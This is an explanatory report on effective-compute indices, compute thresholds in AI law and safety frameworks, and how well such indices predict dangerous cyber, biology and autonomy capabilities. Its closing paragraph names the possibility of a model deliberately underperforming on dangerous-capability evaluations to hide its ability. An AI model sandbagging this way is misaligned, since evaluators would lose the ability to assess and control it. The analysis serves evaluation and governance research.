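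This version is easier to measure because it doesn't require the value of the slope k, the most uncertain number in the worked index, as long as k is constant. Doubling the yearly rise in capability then doubles the log growth of effective compute, whatever k is. The capability scale still has to be evenly spaced, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

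### OpenAI's twofold rule

In December 2023, OpenAI chose a shorter interval, planning to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also assigned the "critical" level of risk to any model that could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency. OpenAI would not further develop a model that remained at that level after safety measures.

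Outsiders could hardly have checked the twofold rule. The worked index has a slope of 5 ECI points, so doubling effective compute adds about 3.5 points. That is slightly less than the width of the 90% interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most precisely measured of the index's five models. OpenAI could have detected smaller changes from the loss curves of its own training runs.

OpenAI replaced the framework with a second version in April 2025. The new version covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, so the decision to assess a model depends on a judgment about its abilities rather than on legal compute thresholds. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and does depend on those thresholds.

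### The legal thresholds

Article 51 of the AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

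California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to check whether they meet the threshold. Developers that pass it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Those that pass only the compute threshold have lighter disclosure duties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

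Even a raw count needs rules about what to include. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the compute that developers use to generate synthetic training data as well as pretraining and fine-tuning compute. In the earlier example of a teacher model, including the compute for synthetic data raises the student's total from 6 × 10^22 to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, above the guidelines' indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model.

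Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A smaller modification can still improve a model substantially. Epoch AI's figures imply that turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added only about 18% to its compute, yet its ECI score rose by 6.6 points. At a slope of 5, that gain is equivalent to almost four times the training compute. DeepSeek modified its own model, but an outside company that did the same would have stayed well below the one-third threshold.

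### Clauses that invite an index

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. This most naturally means that the threshold should fall as methods improve.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and all developers use equally good methods, matching the frontier takes five times as much compute each year. A threshold set at a fixed fraction of frontier compute would then rise from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, regardless of algorithmic progress. The Commission would first have to decide whether the law should follow a fixed level of capability or the frontier, because an index can't settle that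 question.

California's clause is more open, requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. An index of effective compute would do badly on all three criteria as the legal test, but the department could still use one as evidence when choosing a new FLOP threshold.

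### What a falling threshold would catch

If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, regulators who want a threshold to keep marking that level would have to divide the original threshold by g^t after t years. The table applies this formula to thresholds set in 2024, using values of g that span Anson Ho's range of 2 to 50.

| Yearly gain | 10^25 after two years | 10^26 after two years | Examples newly above the lower EU threshold |
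|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | The smallest Llama 3.1 model as well |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 10^24 | Llama 2-70B, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 as well |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^22 | The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 as well |

If the threshold for systemic risk were divided by 10 each year to correct for algorithmic progress, it would fall to the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model within two years. Nearly every general-purpose model would then count as a systemic risk. If the threshold were divided by 50 each year, the rule would cover a version of GPT-3 that does no better than guessing on MMLU.

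That last result comes from a flaw in the approach as well as an extreme rate. Lowering the threshold for everyone assumes that every developer uses the latest methods. An old or inefficient model is much less capable than an efficient new one trained with the same FLOP, but the law would treat them the same. The alternative is to leave the threshold at 10^25 and multiply each model's FLOP by its own compute-equivalent gain since 2024. GPT-3 would then stay far below the threshold, but regulators would have to estimate a gain for every model.

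### Counting FLOP or adjusting it

The main argument for raw FLOP is that a developer can calculate it from its plans before training starts, so the law can impose duties early. SB 53 covers developers that have begun a training run and intend to exceed 10^26 operations, and the AI Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that their model will pass the threshold. A developer usually can't calculate an adjusted figure until it has test results. It could forecast the figure from smaller runs, but regulators would then have to check the forecast too.

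Raw FLOP is also easier to verify, because an auditor can compare chip records with a calculation from the model's size and training data. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30%. To estimate effective compute that accurately from the ECI, with a slope of 5, a regulator would need to know a model's score to within about 1.3 points, even if the slope were known exactly. Even the interval around DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score extends almost 2 points either way.

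A legal trigger would also give companies close to an adjusted threshold a reason to seek low benchmark scores, whereas developers now gain from high ones. A company could, for example, test its model at low reasoning effort, which cuts gpt-oss-20b's score on competition mathematics by more than half. Regulators could set the test conditions or run the tests themselves, but companies could still dispute the choice of benchmarks and the slope in court. The pressure Karnofsky describes arose under a voluntary policy, and legal penalties would probably make it stronger.

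Supporters of an adjustment can point to models that a raw compute count misclassifies. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold, and scores 129 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149, but its pretraining took only about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the threshold. Its legal status could therefore depend on whether fine-tuning or synthetic data added another 7%, which would put it over.

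The adjusted figure depends on the slope used. With slopes from 4.0 to 5.6, Llama 3.1-405B's methods would have needed between 1.4 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even the low estimate is more than 100 times the EU threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't matter here, though it would for models near the threshold. A raw count can be badly wrong even about a model whose adjusted figure is far from the threshold.

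Developers can also lower their raw compute count by training on the output of another company's model, or by shifting compute from training to inference. The Commission's rule on synthetic data partly closes the first loophole, but no threshold on training compute closes the second.

The EU's rules already allow for a compromise in which raw FLOP is a first filter and the Commission can designate models that the filter misses. An index would fit most easily into the periodic reviews, where regulators could use it to choose the next raw threshold. Developers would keep counting FLOP between reviews. If regulators set the threshold too low, the revenue test in California and New York would still spare small developers the heaviest duties, but the AI Act has no such test.

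## Whether such an index predicts dangerous capabilities

To be useful as a safety trigger, an index of effective compute has to predict how models that weren't used to fit it, preferably later ones, perform on tests of dangerous capabilities. It also has to predict this better than raw training compute, release date or a general capability score such as the ECI.

Whether effective compute predicts dangerous capabilities depends on how researchers calculate it. One way is to convert a model's capability score into the compute that the base methods would need to reach that score. The result is the capability score in different units, so it ranks models in the same order and can't predict their ranking on tests of dangerous capabilities any better than the score does.

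The alternative is to multiply the model's training compute by an average gain for its release date. A developer can do this before training, because it needs no test scores, but the result depends only on compute and release date.

The two methods can give very different results. At the worked index's average gain of 5.4 times a year, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 5 times the effective compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Calculated from the two models' ECI scores with a slope of 5, the ratio is 57. The average gain is applied as if Llama 3.1-405B were typical of its time, although it scored poorly for its compute.

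### Why a shared trend proves little

AI models have improved at almost everything, so nearly any two measures of ability will be strongly correlated across models from different years. Suppose two test scores rise steadily for six years, and each model deviates from the two trends randomly and independently, by about four months' worth of progress. The R² between the scores (the share of the variation in one that a linear fit to the other explains) would be 0.93. But a model ahead of the trend on one test would be no more likely to be ahead on the other, so one score wouldn't help predict the other once the release date was known.

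A stricter test is whether models that are ahead of the index's trend are also ahead of the trend on the dangerous-capability test. Comparing models released at about the same time also removes the trend that the two measures share.

Two measures may also agree because researchers built them in similar ways. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that METR's time horizon, like the ECI, is a form of item response theory, and that it uses the time humans need to complete tasks as its external scale. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests that capability scores may be biased towards straight lines, because benchmark designers react to new models and developers react to new benchmarks.

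### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto came closest to directly testing effective compute in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families and reduced each model's scores to three numbers, which together explained about 97% of the variation in the scores. For each task they wanted to predict, they combined the three numbers into a single score and converted it into the FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same score, which is effective compute with Llama 2's methods as the base.

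Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted how 30 larger models would do on four tasks. Earlier researchers had thought models learn these tasks, such as unscrambling words, suddenly. For two arithmetic tasks, the compute limit was even lower. Predictions from the capability measures were much more accurate than those from raw training compute. The curves were published in May 2024, and by September they had also proved accurate for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B.

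This is good evidence that correcting compute for differences in method helps. But none of the tasks was dangerous, and the best combination of the three numbers varied by task. The best combination for tests of AI agents, for example, gave a lot of weight to programming. A model's effective compute therefore differs by task, and an index with one figure per model loses some accuracy.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined dangerous knowledge using WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). The questions are mostly harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues ranked 26 chat models by WMDP score and by general capability, and also ranked the 21 with known or estimated compute by that compute.

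| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with capability score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Computer security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The correlations in the original are negative because a higher score means less dangerous knowledge, but the table omits the minus signs. The capability score did no better than raw compute, and the small differences are probably noise. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.96. The choice of models also favored raw compute. They ranged from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and the ones the paper lists by score came out within about a year of each other, so differences in size would have outweighed differences in method. Effective compute should be most useful for comparing models of similar size from different years.

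*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether curves fitted to older models could predict newer models' scores on six general benchmarks, using 38 models in total.

| Information about the newer model | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Capability score from other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Rating from users who compare models' answers | 8.0 |
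| Training compute, corrected for small models trained on extra text | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The order changes when a forecaster wants to predict how the best models will perform before anyone has tested them, and so has to predict the capability score too. Predicting the score from release date gave an error of 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 from compute. Pimpale and colleagues didn't try combining compute and date, which is the form of effective compute that a developer can calculate before training. That would be the most relevant comparison, and it would be easy to run on the same data.

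They also extrapolated user ratings from release dates and predicted when the best AI agents would score 90% on two tests. Readers can check these forecasts against later results.

| Test | Forecast (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | Close to the maximum in April 2026 |

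The same method was nearly right about the software ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, but it predicted the model's hacking ability eight months later than it appeared. The forum discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview* gives the software result, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the hacking result.

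### Autonomy

Several people used capability scores to predict Mythos Preview's time horizon, a measure of autonomy, before METR published it. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a regression on 14 reasoning models, with an R² of 0.977. The fit in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had an R² above 0.99. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the rise in Anthropic's index into doublings of the time horizon.

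| Source | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue | 16 hours | none |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | 40 hours | 5.5 hours |
| *Over eight months of progress in two* | 87 hours | none |
| METR's measurement of an early version | more than 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

Despite the close fits, the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest. The time horizon grows exponentially with the capability score, so small differences in the score become large differences in hours. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI roughly estimated that the time horizon doubled with each gain of 5 points. At that rate, the spread of forecasts is equivalent to about 12 points.

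METR's tests can't settle which forecast was best, because few of its tasks take longer than 16 hours. The 80% time horizon can be measured, and it was 3.1 hours, compared with a forecast of 5.5. At the recent growth rate of 10 times a year, that difference is equivalent to only about three months of progress. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that this isn't a fair test of the forecast, because METR tested an early version of the model and the forecast used the score of the later release.

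The same post shows how fragile such an index can be. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to build its index from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. When it released Claude Opus 4.8, it based that model's score on 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used before, and all the scores on its chart shifted slightly. The predicted 50% horizon for Mythos Preview fell from 40 to 34 hours, although the model hadn't changed.

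A long time horizon on software tasks doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. As of October 2026, the ECI was still rising steadily, but models could not yet automate AI research, according to Epoch AI's new test of that ability (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An index can show that models are getting closer to the threshold for such an ability, but researchers have to test for the ability itself to find out where the threshold lies.

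### Cyber

The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. In June 2026, using an earlier version with about 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

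The general index might not have given warning of this. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the general ECI's existing trend. Raw compute might not have helped either. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP, which is also roughly on trend. Seven months of progress is about 8 ECI points, or a fivefold difference in effective compute at a slope of 5. However, Anthropic's internal index did show a jump, so the choice of benchmarks may matter more than how they are combined.

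Epoch AI scales the Cyber ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can show a sudden jump in cyber capabilities but not whether they have grown faster than general capabilities over the long run.

The general score does better on ordinary models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ECI score is close to that of GPT-5, which came out 8 months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open-weight models with older closed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a model released 5 months before it on 70 short hacking tasks, but did worse than a model released 7 months before it in a long simulated attack on a company network. The general index was therefore a fair guide to this model's cyber ability, but it could be off by a few months in either direction depending on the test.

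### Biology

There is less direct evidence on biology. The WMDP correlations are based on a test of knowledge, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that leaked questions can inflate such scores and that benchmark results don't necessarily show experimental ability. Meta used harder tests on its Code World Model, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The model did no better than other open models of similar general capability, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 is a few months behind the leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks. These results are to be expected if general ability predicts biological ability, but they cover only two models.

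Developers can also reduce a model's dangerous capabilities without much loss of its general ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an unlearning method that lowered a model's score on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, while largely preserving its general capabilities. The model's effective compute would be nearly the same before and after, so if the knowledge is really gone, the index would overstate the danger.

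Specialised biology models are a bigger problem, because they process sequences of DNA or proteins instead of answering questions. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on DNA from many species, took about 2 × 10^24. Both are well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Neither can take the tests behind the ECI, so an index that relies on those tests can't assign them an effective compute value.

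Multiplying a biology model's compute by the average algorithmic gain for language models wouldn't help, since there is no reason to expect the two kinds of model to improve at the same rate. Compute also doesn't measure what a biology model has learned. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, which should make it less dangerous than its compute suggests.

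One way to cover specialised biological models is to set a lower compute threshold for them. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Another way is to test these models separately, starting with cheap benchmarks, as one company does whose rules appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). An index of language models alone covers only part of the AI that biologists use. They acknowledge using language models almost as much as tools like AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

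### Tools, post-training and GLM-5.3

Better tools can also raise a model's abilities without extra training. With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues tested it, while the best public scaffold reached 62%. Giving a model more information can also help. On the hacking benchmark CyberGym, GPT-4.1 succeeded 3% of the time with the least information about a vulnerability and 17% with the most, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

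Post-training can have a similar effect with little extra compute. noze also reports that three successive models from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 23.5% (GLM-4.7), 43.2% (GLM-5) and 68.7% (GLM-5.1) on CyberGym. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are fine-tuning their open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox in offline tests, without human help and for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI couldn't replicate this with Chrome. Anthropic had reported comparable abilities in its own models by June, so an openly available model reached them within months.

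Anyone forecasting from an average rate of algorithmic progress would have expected a much longer wait. GLM-5's pretraining took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Mythos Preview took 10^27, that is about 150 times as much. Algorithmic progress of 10 times a year would take 2.2 years to close that gap, and even 50 times a year would take more than 15 months.

The comparison is rough because Z.ai may have used more compute for GLM-5.3 than for GLM-5, the figure for Mythos Preview is a guess, and building these exploits probably doesn't require a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Z.ai may also have had help from other companies' models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers suspect it trained GLM-5.2 on output from American models. But regulators would have faced the same uncertainties, and the average rate would have falsely reassured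 them.

### Smooth scores and sudden success

A dangerous ability can appear quickly even if the index rises smoothly. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. If a model completes each step with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole attack is that probability raised to the power of 32.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
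|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If scores on a benchmark of single steps rise as steeply as scores on ARC-AGI, going from 90% to 98% takes about 8 ECI points, or seven months at the recent pace. Over those seven months, complete attacks go from rare to more likely than not. Real models can retry failed steps, so the actual curve will differ.

Mythos Preview completed another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. The jump may be less sudden than it looks, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. Ruan and colleagues found that performance followed steep but smooth curves on tasks where it had seemed to jump suddenly when researchers had only a few models. AISI also counts the steps completed, which gives an earlier warning than counting complete attacks.

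Predicting when models will acquire a dangerous ability is harder than predicting the order in which they will acquire it. If the ability appears at a certain ECI score, an error of 5 points in that score moves the forecast by about four months at the recent pace of 14 points a year, or by ten months at the older pace of 6 points a year. Converting the score to effective compute adds the uncertainty in the slope k. If the threshold is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, models reach it in 2.0 years with a k of 4.0 and 2.8 years with a k of 5.6. A regulator who sets the threshold in ECI points avoids this added uncertainty.

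Changes in the trend can matter even more. METR's old estimate of progress implied that time horizons would take 23 months to grow tenfold, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts it at 12 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster on three of four measures. A forecaster working before that change could have misjudged when a capability would arrive even with a perfect index.

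### Missed dangers, false alarms and warning time

| Measure | When it is available | Dangers it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Before training | Efficient, specialised or heavily post-trained models | Large models with poor methods |
| Compute times an average gain | Before training | Models with unusually good methods | Recent models with poor methods |
| General capability score | After testing | Jumps in one field; biology models | Capable models without the dangerous knowledge |
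| Domain score | After specialised testing | Abilities that the tests don't cover | Models that pass tests but can't carry out an attack |

Raw compute gives the longest warning for a planned training run, but it will produce more and more false alarms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. Suppose 10 of those 165 were dangerous, and a better index flagged 9 of them along with a fifth of the others. Of the 40 flagged models, 31 would be false alarms. That many false alarms would be acceptable if a flag only led to further testing, but not if it blocked a release.

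Capability scores give less warning of the first dangerous model, since no one can test it until it has been trained, but they can still give warning of the models that follow. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. GLM-5.3's browser exploits fit this pattern. But the warning came from testing frontier models directly, and would have been available without any estimate of effective compute.

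An index could correctly predict dangerous capabilities and still not predict harm. According to Stewart, Epoch AI's data show no rise in cyber incidents since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This may be because defenders are using the same models, or because attackers haven't adopted them yet.

### Compute thresholds, indices and direct tests

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds altogether, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists fine-tuning as a loophole alongside inference compute and distillation, because it typically takes less than 1% of a model's original training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 have since strengthened Hooker's case. The WMDP correlations are evidence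 against it, since raw compute ranked models by dangerous knowledge about as well as a capability score did. But those models predate reasoning models, so the correlations may no longer hold.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. They want compute to be a first filter that identifies models for closer examination, while capability tests determine which safeguards a developer needs. Raw compute suits this role because developers can count it early and outsiders can verify it. They consider effective compute a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Measurement is hardest when effective compute is calculated from test scores. Multiplying raw compute by an average gain from algorithmic progress is easy but less accurate.

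Later developments have weakened some of their supporting arguments. They recommended leaving out fine-tuning compute, which was usually about 1% of pretraining compute and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since raised that share. They also expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, but DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1-405B, outscored it with an eleventh of the compute.

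Compute can still serve as a first filter if it is used only to add scrutiny. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using compute to set a floor, so that a large model always gets a minimum level of scrutiny but a small one can still move to a higher tier based on its test results. This approach catches dangerous small models only if someone tests them.

Others would test every model for dangerous abilities instead of relying on proxies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk. A compute threshold would not have been a reliable reason for the delay. Direct tests also detected the jump in Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, which the general index may not have shown.

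But a good test result is weak evidence of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that companies also find it hard to decide which results should count as dangerous. And a thorough evaluation is expensive, so regulators need a way to choose which of hundreds of models to examine first.

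A capability index can help with that choice, and evaluators can also use it to check their tests. If a model does much worse on a dangerous-capability evaluation than its general score predicts, the evaluators may have used a poor scaffold, or the model may be hiding its ability. A gap like the one between the predicted 5.5 hours and the measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview should prompt evaluators to consider both possibilities, although the simpler explanation in that case was that METR had tested an earlier version of the model.
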